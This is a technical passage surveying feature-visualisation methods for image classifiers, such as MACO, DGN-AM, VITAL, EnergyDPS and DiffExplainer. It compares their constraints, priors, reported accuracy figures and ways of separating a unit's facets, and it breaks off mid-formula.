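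*Feature Visualization* treats colour in a similar way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the method measures these correlations in the training images and optimises uncorrelated mixtures of the three colours.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

The Fourier method worked well on networks such as GoogLeNet and VGG, but Fel and colleagues found that it failed on larger ones, however many transformations they added. They used a vision transformer to generate ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the magnitudes of the waves that make up the images. High frequencies were far stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs, which was not the case for images from older networks. They suggest that the extra weight on low frequencies stops working in very deep networks, though they did not establish why.

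Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), prevents the search from changing the magnitudes at all:

1. Take a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average the magnitude of each wave over all of them. Call the result r. This has to be done only once.
2. Choose a starting phase φ for every wave.
3. Build the picture x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
4. Add a little random noise to the picture, crop it at random (to about a quarter of it, on average) and enlarge the crop to the network's input size.
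5. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and update them. Keep the gradient with respect to the pixels as well.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 256 times in the published experiments.
7. Average the stored pixel gradients into a transparency map, and fade out the parts of the picture where they were small.

The whole search can be written as

φ* = argmax E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

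Changing a wave's phase moves it without making it stronger. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so changing the phases alone can create shapes. Fel and colleagues fixed the waves' magnitudes because earlier experiments had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

Unlike the Fourier method, MACO changes the set of maxima, because it excludes every picture whose magnitudes differ from r. This rules out practically every real photograph, since r is an average. It also rules out a single very strong wave, which would best activate a unit that responds to fine, regular stripes. The picture must also contain as much variation as an average photograph, even if the unit responds only to a small object, so the rest of the variation has to appear somewhere in the picture. The transparency map hides some of it, but only changes how the finished picture looks.

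### How MACO performs on large networks

In the original tests, MACO beat the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues gave the optimised images to six other classifiers and counted how often the classifiers chose the intended class. For images from a ResNet, the figures were 82 to 97 per cent with MACO and 20 to 64 per cent with the Fourier method. For images from a vision transformer, they were 48 to 84 per cent with MACO and 25 to 62 per cent with the Fourier method. People also did better with MACO's images in a separate prediction test.

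Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *VITAL*, which introduces a competing method based on the statistics of real images. They generated images for every ImageNet class and classified them with both the network under study and a CLIP model. The table gives the percentage of images assigned to the intended class.

| Network | Fourier, same network | MACO, same network | Fourier, CLIP | MACO, CLIP |
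|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 10.3 | 17.5 |

CLIP recognised 65 to 71 per cent of real photographs in the same test. MACO still beats the Fourier method nearly everywhere, but even the network used to generate its images assigns most of them to the wrong class. For instance, the ResNet50 image for "Maltese dog" scored highest as a silky terrier and second highest as a coral reef. This may be partly because MACO maximised the intended class's score, which doesn't stop other classes from scoring higher.

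An accuracy of 29 per cent on the original ResNet50 is hard to reconcile with more than 80 per cent on six other classifiers. The two teams used different versions of the networks and different image sizes, and each was testing its own method against a rival. Image size clearly affects accuracy, since ResNet50's accuracy on MACO's images fell from 29.4 per cent at 224 pixels across to 2.1 per cent at 1,024, although Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read.

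In a test on 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, MACO's images activated the neurons less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated each one most, and so did the Fourier images. Both methods are meant to find the strongest response, but they missed stronger ones already in the dataset, either because the constraints excluded those images or because the search got stuck.

### From weak to strong constraint

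*Feature Visualization* orders the constraints from weakest to strongest. With no constraint, the search finds adversarial patterns. Frequency penalties are the weakest constraint, followed by random transformations and then learned models of images. The strongest constraint restricts the search to existing photographs. MACO, a later method, belongs somewhere before learned models because it takes only one set of average magnitudes from photographs.

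The best point on this spectrum depends on the purpose. In the example of the bird on a branch, suppose the unit responds to birds. Under a weak constraint, the search may return noise that activates the unit more than any bird does. The viewer learns something real about the network from this noise, but little about how the unit behaves on photographs. Under a strong constraint, such as an image generator trained on photographs, the result may be a bird on a branch, and the viewer can't tell whether the branch raised the activation or the generator added it because birds and branches often appear together.

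Images that look natural also tend to score lower. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on FlexiViT, removing first the random crops and then the added noise. The class score rose from 5.05 to 8.18 and then to 11.7, while the images became less like photographs. They also warn that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a misleading cue the network relies on.

A constraint's effect depends on what it measures as well as on its strength. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a photograph and penalises moving away from it. With no penalty the picture changes beyond recognition, and with a very large one it hardly changes. Penalising distance in pixels produces a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, much like an adversarial example, whereas penalising distance in the activations of an early layer produces visible changes concentrated in the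 parts of the photograph that matter to the unit. The paper recommends the Fourier method for most such searches, even though MACO was available. One likely reason is that MACO would replace the photograph's own magnitudes with the average.

Hand-made constraints have an advantage in the case of the bird. A smoothness penalty or a set of average magnitudes contains no branches, so any branch that appears under one of them came from the network's gradient.

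## Learned image models and natural image statistics

On large networks, hand-made constraints still produce many pictures that nobody can recognise. A second group of methods relies much more on photographs. Most search only among pictures that a trained image generator can produce. One, VITAL, uses no generator and instead makes the picture's activations resemble those of real photographs. The resulting images are much easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell which parts are there because of the unit.

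### Searching the inputs of a generator

An image generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, applied activation maximisation to the code y instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

At each step, the computer runs the code through the generator to get a picture, then the picture through the network under study to get the activation. Backpropagation then carries the gradient back through both networks to the code, which is the only part that changes. The researchers called the method DGN-AM, for "deep generator network" and "activation maximisation".

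Their generator came from earlier work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who had trained it to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They trained it to match each photograph in both its pixels and its CaffeNet activations. They also trained a second network to tell generated images from photographs, and rewarded the generator when that network classified its images as photographs.

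The choice of layer for the code made a large difference. The best pictures came from codes for CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, where each of the 4,096 numbers depends on the whole photograph. Codes for convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each number in such a code affects only a small area, so nothing coordinates the areas to show, for example, one robin rather than four. These codes also contain far more numbers, which may make the search harder.

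The same generator worked well on an AlexNet that others had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as ballrooms and jail cells. It did worse on GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, either because these networks differ more from CaffeNet or because the gradient has to pass through more layers. The researchers chose their settings by how good the pictures looked. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so a clear picture is not evidence of a strong response.

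### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM produced images with little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run ended with a close-up of one plant against a green background. The nine training photographs with the highest activations looked much the same, while randomly chosen cardoon photographs varied far more.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to fix this by sampling pictures according to their probability instead of searching for the best one. If p(x) is the probability of picture x among natural images and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c, then

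p(x | c) ∝ p(x) p(c | x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A picture is likely under this formula if it looks natural and the classifier assigns it to the class. The update has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient makes the picture more natural, and the second makes it more typical of the class. The noise is a random number for each pixel, with standard deviation ε₃.

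The class gradient uses the logarithm of the probability. Earlier researchers had trouble with raw probabilities, partly because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, the raw gradient is only a thousandth as large as the logarithm's, and the search hardly moves.

Nobody has a formula for p(x), so the prior gradient needs an approximation. A denoising autoencoder is a network R trained to remove random noise from its input. If that noise has standard deviation σ, then

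∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The difference between the cleaned picture and the original thus gives the direction in which the picture becomes more natural.

The same update applies to a generator's code h, except that R now cleans codes. For example, if the code is a single number, h = 2, with R(h) = 1.5 and ε₁ = 0.2, the prior term is 0.2 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.1. If the class term is 0.3 and the random draw is 0.05, the new code is 2 − 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 2.25.

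### What the noise does for variety

In theory, noise turns maximisation into sampling. Without noise, the search climbs to a nearby maximum and stays there, but the right amount keeps it moving, so that it visits each kind of image about as often as its probability warrants. A single long run can then produce many different images. Nguyen and colleagues only approximate this, because they set the three multipliers by hand and leave out a step that would reject unlikely moves.

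In practice, the noise contributed very little. The table compares four of the versions they tried.

| Version | ε₁ (prior) | ε₃ (noise) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with a denoising autoencoder | 1 | 25.6 | Pictures turn blurry and change slowly |
| DGN-AM, no learned prior on codes | 0 | 10⁻¹⁷ | Better pictures, but almost no change over many steps |
| Codes, with a separate autoencoder | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Much like DGN-AM |
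| Codes, with the generator as part of the autoencoder | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | Best pictures, with a lot of variety |

In the last version, R is a round trip in which the generator turns the code into a picture and AlexNet turns the picture back into a code. This version uses the same negligible amount of noise as the DGN-AM run, so the extra variety must come from the prior gradient. When the researchers set ε₁ to zero for the class "planetarium", the run kept producing the same planetarium. With a small ε₁ it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁ it produced generic pictures that no longer belonged to the class.

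More noise often made the images worse and did not reliably make the runs move faster. This may be specific to the best version, whose autoencoder was trained without added noise. A related version trained with noise moved slightly faster but produced slightly worse images. The researchers judged both speed and image quality by eye.

The finished images were still less varied than ImageNet photographs. They averaged 0.23, against 0.10 for the photographs, on a scale where lower values mean that images of the same class differ more. A separate classifier, Google's Inception network, also classified them less accurately, assigning 59.6 per cent of the generated images to the intended class, against 76.1 per cent of the photographs.

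For inner units, a varied set of images revealed things that a single image could not. One AlexNet neuron was already known as a face detector. Ten runs of 200 steps produced 2,000 images for it, and the researchers kept only those to which it responded clearly more strongly than the other neurons at the same position. A random selection of 400 included human faces from many angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows look like eye sockets, which someone testing a face detector might not have thought to try.

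### Matching the activations of real photographs

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented in 2025, changes the picture until its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of a set of real photographs, the reference images. It does not maximise the unit's activation.

VITAL compares the two distributions by sorting the activations. Suppose a channel has only three positions, with activations (3, 1, 2) for the current picture and (10, 30, 20) for a reference photograph.

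1. Sort the reference activations from smallest to largest, which gives (10, 20, 30).
2. Rank the picture's own activations. The 3 is the largest, the 1 is the smallest and the 2 is in the middle.
3. Give each position the reference value of the same rank. The target is (30, 10, 20).

The loss is the average squared difference between the picture's activations and the target:

(27² + 9² + 18²) / 3 = 378

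Gradient descent on the pixels then reduces the sum of this loss over all channels and the chosen layers, plus small penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

The reference photograph had its largest activation in the second position, but the target has it in the first, where the picture's activation was already largest. The loss therefore controls how strongly and how widely a pattern occurs in the picture, but not where it occurs. This discourages the repetition common in MACO's images, because few photographs repeat a pattern such as a dog's eye at every position. The lack of control over position is also a weakness. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in an image of a Persian cat, which they attribute to this loss, and people found images of complicated scenes, such as those with ambulances, hard to interpret.

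With several reference images, VITAL averages the sorted activations. If a second photograph has activations (0, 40, 20), its sorted values are (0, 20, 40), the average is (5, 20, 35) and the target becomes (35, 5, 20). When the photographs show very different things, the average may not represent any of them well, so VITAL can also cluster the references and make a separate image for each cluster.

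### Choosing and weighting the references

For a class unit, the references are 50 randomly chosen training photographs of that class. An inner unit has no class, so VITAL cuts the training photographs into patches and measures how strongly each patch activates the unit. The references are the 50 patches with the highest activations, with at most one per photograph.

These patches also contain things the unit does not respond to. If a unit responds to birds' beaks, many of its patches may also contain grass. Channels for grass will be active in the references, and matching those activations would put grass into the generated image. VITAL therefore multiplies every activation by a relevance score before sorting.

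Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the scores. It divides a unit's response among the activations in the previous layer, then divides each share among the activations in the layer before that, and so on. If grass contributes nothing to the beak unit, its channels have zero relevance, so their weighted activations are also zero and the loss no longer rewards grass. For a direction in a layer, the calculation starts from the direction's weights instead of a single neuron.

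Görgün and colleagues use relevance scores for inner units but leave them out of their main results for classes. When they added the scores for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed little besides the cap, with no stem. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people can interpret and one faithful to how the network decides.

### VITAL's automatic scores

The next table extends the earlier comparison of MACO's images. It again gives the percentages that the network under study and CLIP assigned to the intended class. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the class score and matches feature statistics, but it doesn't work with vision transformers.

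| Images | ResNet50, same network | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, same network | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

The near-perfect accuracy on the same network is unsurprising, because VITAL matches activations in the last layers, where the network has largely separated the classes. An image that matches those activations should therefore get the right label. CLIP's results are better evidence that VITAL's images are recognisable, because CLIP took no part in making them. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised them slightly more often than real photographs, probably because an image based on the average of 50 photographs is more typical of its class than many individual photographs.

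DeepInversion's figure of 29.9 per cent is for batches of 64 images, and it drops to 4.7 per cent when images are made one at a time. VITAL makes a single class image in about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. VITAL's images for inner units take two to three minutes.

VITAL also did better than MACO and the Fourier method in Görgün and colleagues' test on inner neurons, which compared optimised images with the photographs that activated the neurons most strongly. A randomly chosen optimised image activated a neuron more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs with probability 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL scored highest even though it doesn't try to maximise the activation.

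None of these scores measures whether everything in the picture matters to the unit. For example, CLIP would recognise a lawn mower on grass whether or not the network used the grass.

### Sampling from a tilted distribution

VITAL aims at an average of its references. EnergyDPS, which *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in May 2026, draws separate samples from

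q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is again the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β = 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. As β grows, more of the samples are images that strongly activate the unit.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations s of 0, 2 and 4. For β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(s) gives 0.90, 0.67 and 0.55. Dividing these by their sum, 2.11, gives the shares in the table.

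| Kind | Natural share | Activation | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.09 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.01 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Average activation | | | 1.66 | 3.62 |

Maximising the activation would return only the third kind, so a viewer would never learn about the second kind, which is nine times as common. Sampling returns both. But with β = 1 it also returns many images of the first kind, which don't activate the unit at all, so β has to be large enough to make these rare.

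Activation maximisation still has this problem when an image prior is added, because it searches for the single image with the largest log p(x) + β s(x). In this example, that image is of the first kind when β is below about 1.12 and of the third kind when β is above it. The second kind does not maximise the sum for any β, even though it makes up almost a third of the samples at β = 1.

The formula for q comes from a constrained optimisation problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q is from p:

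KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

Among all image distributions whose average activation is at least m, the one that diverges least from natural images has the form p(x) exp(β s(x)). Here p(x) is the probability density of natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and m determines β.

A search of existing photographs amounts to a different choice of q, one that keeps only images whose activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the second and third kinds of image in the example remain in a ratio of nine to one, and their average activation is 2.2. Raising the threshold above 2 removes the second kind, so a small change in the threshold can change what the unit appears to respond to. The tilted distribution, by contrast, changes smoothly with β.

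A tilted distribution with the same average of 2.2 has shares of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. Its divergence from natural images is 1.51, compared with 2.30 for the threshold. The tilted distribution's divergence is never larger than the threshold's, but being closer to natural images does not always help the viewer. Here it is closer partly because 29 per cent of its samples leave the unit inactive.

### How EnergyDPS draws its samples

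Real images don't come in three kinds with known probabilities, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model trained on images. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. EnergyDPS changes each step as follows:

1. Predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Take the usual denoising step, which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Calculate the unit's activation on the predicted image, and move the noisy image along the gradient of that activation, scaled by β.

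Each run starts from different noise, so repeated runs give different images without an explicit reward for variety. The paper gives a proof that the procedure samples from q under mild conditions. The procedure takes more time and memory than ordinary activation maximisation because it uses many denoising steps.

The paper tests the method on 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained on a DINOv3 encoder. With the settings used, average activations were similar, at 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. EnergyDPS scored better on two automatic measures of image quality, 0.58 against 0.42 and 6.8 against 4.5. These measures rate how good a picture looks, regardless of the unit, and a model trained on images should score well on them.

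### Steering a diffusion model through a prompt

DiffExplainer, by Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, also uses a diffusion model but changes only its text prompt. Each word of a prompt enters the model as a vector. The method leaves one or more of these vectors free and adjusts them by gradient ascent, so they needn't correspond to real words. With t for the prompt, z for the starting noise and G for the diffusion model, the goal is

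t* = argmax E_z[ a(G(z, t)) ]

where E_z is the average over starting noise. Each step of the search uses new noise. With fixed noise, the prompt would fit one particular picture and lose the ability to produce others. To keep the cost down, the researchers use a fast kind of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

A finished prompt can produce any number of images, but the objective does not reward covering different kinds of image. If one kind activates the unit more than another, the best prompt always produces the first kind, and its images differ only in what the diffusion model varies for a given prompt.

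The researcher can also direct the search to one aspect of a class by starting the prompt with "a texture of" or "a shape of". In another version, the free vector has to be a real word, so the resulting prompt can be read as text. For the class "bee" in a ResNet50, this version produced "a picture of flower cluster".

Pennisi and colleagues used the images to check which inner features of a ResNet50 respond to a class's object and which respond to something that accompanies it. They generated ten images per feature and used other models to measure how much of each image the object filled. For animals and other living things, the results agreed with existing human labels more than 80 per cent of the time when all five of a class's main features were of the same type. For classes with both types, agreement was only about 50 per cent. The researchers attribute this to poor labels, but they have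 no independent check to rule out errors in their own method.

In a separate study, 100 computer science students rated how well optimised images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for those from an earlier method that changes a photograph's pixels to raise the activation.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that prompts are too restrictive because many inner units respond to patterns that are hard to put into words. On the 100 DINOv3 features, however, DiffExplainer reached an average activation of 15.3, close to EnergyDPS's 16.2. DiffExplainer could therefore activate the features, and its unfavorable results concern the clarity of its images.

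### Does the content come from the unit or from the prior?

The main objection to all these methods is that recognisable content may come from the generator or the reference photographs rather than reflect what the unit responds to. In EnergyDPS, the ratio q(x)/p(x) depends only on the activation, so images with equal activations keep their natural proportions. Suppose a unit responds to birds, branches do not affect its activation, and 60 per cent of bird photographs include a branch. Then 60 per cent of the bird images from a perfect sampler will also include a branch.

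Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then ran DGN-AM on all three with the same generator, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred detail.

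This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force normal layout, colour or sharpness onto every picture. It doesn't settle the case of the branch, because no network in the test learned to recognise an object without its usual surroundings. The same paper argues that grass in an optimised image of a lawn mower is evidence that the unit responds to grass. That inference is weak if the generator has learned that lawn mowers stand on grass.

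DGN-AM's images for "school bus" often showed only part of a bus. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs showed the whole bus in a standard view, so in a second experiment the researchers moved these into a separate class and trained a new network. The images for the new class showed entire buses, which means the generator could already draw them.

A generator can also fail to show something it never learned to produce. When Nguyen and colleagues connected their generator to an image-captioning network, it produced poor images for "people" and "giraffe", which aren't classes in its training set. But it produced convincing alleys and hotel rooms, which aren't classes in that set either, so it is hard to predict what a generator will leave out.

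Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator hides a network's mistaken cues. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, DGN-AM generated bees while DiffExplainer generated flowers. They conclude that the network relies on flowers and that the bees came from the generator. The flowers suggest that CaffeNet's "bee" unit will respond to images without a bee. But bees may also activate the unit, in which case each method has found one kind of image that activates it. The diffusion model also has its own associations. Its pictures for "dog sled" contained dogs, snow and trees, and the trees may be there only because snowy scenes often include them.

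A test with a known answer provides a better argument for DiffExplainer. The researchers trained a network to estimate age from faces, using a dataset in which the faces in each age range came from a different ethnic group. DiffExplainer's images clearly showed this planted association between age and ethnicity, although the researchers give only examples and don't count how often it appeared.

VITAL has no generator, but its reference images cause the same problem. Grass in 50 photographs of lawn mowers will influence the resulting image even if the unit doesn't respond to grass. Görgün and colleagues reasonably address this with relevance weighting. However, they didn't use it for the class images that received high CLIP scores, so nothing limited the influence of irrelevant background on those images.

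EnergyDPS partly answers this, since its formula specifies exactly how much the prior and the activation each contribute. The paper acknowledges that a natural-image prior can still favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. One of its experiments added a second goal, agreement with a text according to CLIP, and gradually increased its weight. The unit's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the pictures became quite different. The activation alone evidently leaves much of a picture undetermined, and a prior can determine the rest just as the text did.

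One way to check a suspicious branch is to cover it and run the picture through the network again. If the activation barely changes, the branch probably came from the prior. Researchers already do this with photographs, sliding a patch across each one and recording where the activation drops.

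## Facets: the different kinds of image that activate one unit

A unit's facets are the visibly different kinds of image that activate it. For example, if CaffeNet's "bee" unit responds both to bees and to flowers without bees, these are two of its facets.

This definition does not explain why the unit responds to each kind. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives several different examples. A unit that detects dog heads responds whether the head faces left, right or straight ahead. A unit for grocery stores responds to both the inside and the outside of a shop. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated categories. Someone who sees two facets therefore still has to work out how, if at all, they are related.

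### Three reasons why the images differ

The dog-head unit has an invariance, meaning that its response hardly changes when the head turns, even though the picture does. Heads at angles between left and right presumably activate the unit too, so "left" and "right" are two points on a continuous range that has no correct number of facets.

An invariance can also produce images that look different but tell us little. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) shuffled the colour channels of a photograph, then adjusted the result to reproduce the original's activations in the last pooling layer of an ImageNet convnet. They show six such images, coloured like pop art, whose activations differ by less than 1 per cent. The images show only that this layer is not very sensitive to overall colour.

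The facets of the "grocery store" class, by contrast, come from variety within the class itself. Rows of produce and a storefront look nothing alike, but photographs of both have the same label in the training data.

*Feature Visualization* describes a channel in GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. No obvious concept covers all three, so the channel is polysemantic. Cats and foxes have similar faces, though, and the channel may not distinguish between them. One unit can therefore be polysemantic and also have an invariance.

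Another GoogLeNet channel responds to many kinds of ball and is harder to classify. It may respond to a round outline regardless of surface, which would be an invariance. Or it may combine separate responses to footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. A plain grey sphere would be a useful test because it has the round outline but none of these balls' surfaces.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on whether anyone thinks of a concept that connects its facets. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a hidden CaffeNet unit whose optimised images look like a mixture of a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 photographs that activate it most also include whales and sharks, so the researchers suggest it may detect "something underwater". They tried two methods that trace a response back to the pixels, but could not tell from either whether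 the unit detects an underwater setting or just combines several kinds of object.

Goh and colleagues judged 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. They considered 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 64 to 88 per cent. They also found that unrelated facets can still have something in common. Santa Claus and the word "turn" are independent cases for one neuron, but in another facet they share a low-level visual feature. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that such pairs may be left over from early training, when the network could not yet tell them apart in that facet.

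### Why a single image mixes facets or leaves some out

Activation maximisation often produces either a nonsensical mix of several facets or a picture of only one. Goh and colleagues say this difference is probably due to mutual inhibition, where evidence for one facet suppresses the response to another.

Let p and q be the amounts of left-facing and right-facing dog head in a picture. Neither can be negative, and p² + q² = 1. If the unit adds the two,

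a = p + q

then the best picture has p = q = 0.71 and an activation of 1.41, compared with 1 for a picture with only one of the heads. With mutual inhibition, the activation could instead be

a = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)

The mixed picture now has an activation of 0, and the two best pictures, which each show a single head, have an activation of 1. A search will end at one of them without revealing that the other exists.

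### Restricting the search to one style

Wei and colleagues separated the facets of a class by clustering its photographs according to their activations in fc7, the layer before the class scores in their network. They called each cluster a "style". The class score is a weighted sum of the fc7 activations, and they maximised it while letting only the fc7 neurons active for one style contribute.

Suppose the class score is 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃ and a style typically has the activations (4, 3, 0). Only the first two neurons are active, so the search maximises 2f₁ + f₂, and activating the third neuron doesn't help. This on-or-off mask ignores the sizes of the activations, 4 and 3, so the class weights determine how much each of the two neurons counts. The method's original paper describes this mask, although *Feature Visualization* summarises the method as optimising for the centres of the clusters.

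The resulting images for a class differ in scale, angle, colour, condition or content. Wei and colleagues also tried masks that switch off a random half of the neurons in fc7 and in the layer before it, as dropout does during training. Different masks produced different poses, species, layouts and scales. Changing the random starting image had a smaller effect on the style, which fits Erhan and colleagues' experience with random starts.

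The method maximises a class score with a random half of its neurons switched off, so the resulting image might activate the original unit only weakly. Running each finished image through the intact network would check for this.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues let only part of the 6-by-6 grid of positions in the last pooling layer contribute. For "terrier", every part of the grid produced dog heads, but for "monastery", the top produced domes, the middle windows and the bottom doors. Domes and doors can appear in the same photograph, so they are parts of one kind of image and not necessarily separate facets.

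### Ten starting points for a bell pepper

Nguyen and colleagues left the network intact and changed the starting image instead. For the class "bell pepper", their method works like this:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "bell pepper" through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 fc7 activations for each one.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
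3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which looks for ten centres that are close to the photographs around them.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation for the "bell pepper" unit ten times, starting from a different average each time.

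Every run uses the same objective and the same two constraints, a total variation penalty and small random shifts. The finished images include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant and peppers on a cutting board. For "grocery store", the facets include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the shop front seen from the car park.

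CaffeNet classified two of the "grocery store" images as "custard apple" and "fig", and ranked "grocery store" second. Many training photographs are similarly ambiguous because they show little except rows of one kind of produce.

One objection is that a finished image may simply retain what was in the average. The evidence on this is mixed. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a single photograph, the search often kept the scenery and colours but redrew the animals, for example changing the number of ostriches. When they blended a photograph of ostrich heads against the sky with one of ostriches on a distant plain, the result showed one scene or the other, not a mixture. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended with a yellow dog. The unit clearly influences what appears. But a blue sky in the starting image may survive only because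 it doesn't lower the activation, so its presence in the result is weak evidence that the unit responds to sky.

Searches for "fishing reel" that started from a photograph containing a fish added more fish instead of reels. This suggests that fish raise the score for "fishing reel", presumably because anglers' photographs often show both.

The method failed to reproduce the seventh bell pepper cluster, which consists of stuffed peppers. Starting from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper also led to a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers may share so many details that the starting image has little influence. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may be so much more common in the training data that most searches lead to them.

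The second explanation points to a problem with the procedure. For class units, the clusters come from photographs that share a label, whether or not the unit responds strongly to them, but a cluster is a facet of the unit only if its photographs activate the unit. Measuring the class score on the stuffed-pepper photographs, with and without the stuffing covered, would help decide between the explanations.

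For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues cluster the 1,000 photographs that activate it most, out of 50,000, which fits the definition of a facet better. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In later layers they differed in the number of objects, and then in the kind of object. The published examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how many units have such facets.

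### Separating the facets of a polysemantic channel

Görgün and colleagues use clusters in VITAL, their method for matching the activations of reference images. They collect 1,000 photograph patches that strongly activate a channel, divide them into clusters with k-means, and make an image for each cluster from 50 reference patches.

In ResNet50, for example, one channel responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and race cars, and a third to abacuses and bell peppers. A fourth responds to submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a kind of songbird). VITAL shows each of these things in separate images, whereas MACO gives a single image for each channel.

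Some of the four channels may not be polysemantic, because the different images that activate them may share a feature. A burrito and a dog's body can both be smooth, tan and elongated, so the channel may respond to that one combination of shape and colour. Clustering separates images that the network as a whole represents differently, even if the channel responds to something they share.

In a second experiment, Görgün and colleagues sorted the training photographs of three ImageNet classes into clusters and made one image per cluster. On a t-SNE map, the images spread out over the clusters. However, VITAL is designed to reproduce the activations of its reference photographs, so ten different sets of references should give ten different images for almost any class. The experiment confirms that VITAL preserves variety already in the photographs, but it doesn't test whether the class unit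 responds to every cluster.

*PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) uses a criterion that depends more directly on the unit. It clusters images by the scores that layer-wise relevance propagation gives the neurons in the layer below. If burritos and dogs activate the channel through the same lower neurons, they should end up in one cluster however different they look. Two clusters would mean that images activate the unit through different lower neurons, but not necessarily that they show different concepts, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads could also be separated this way.

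### Steering towards a named facet

With clustering, the researcher has to name each facet afterwards. Goh and colleagues instead choose a theme first, such as faces, text or architecture. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations in a lower layer of CLIP, to distinguish these images from ordinary ones. They then use the probe's weights w to guide the search.

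Write g(x) for the lower-layer activations and f for the rest of the calculation, so that f(g(x)) is the unit's activation. The search maximises

f(g(x)) + w · ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

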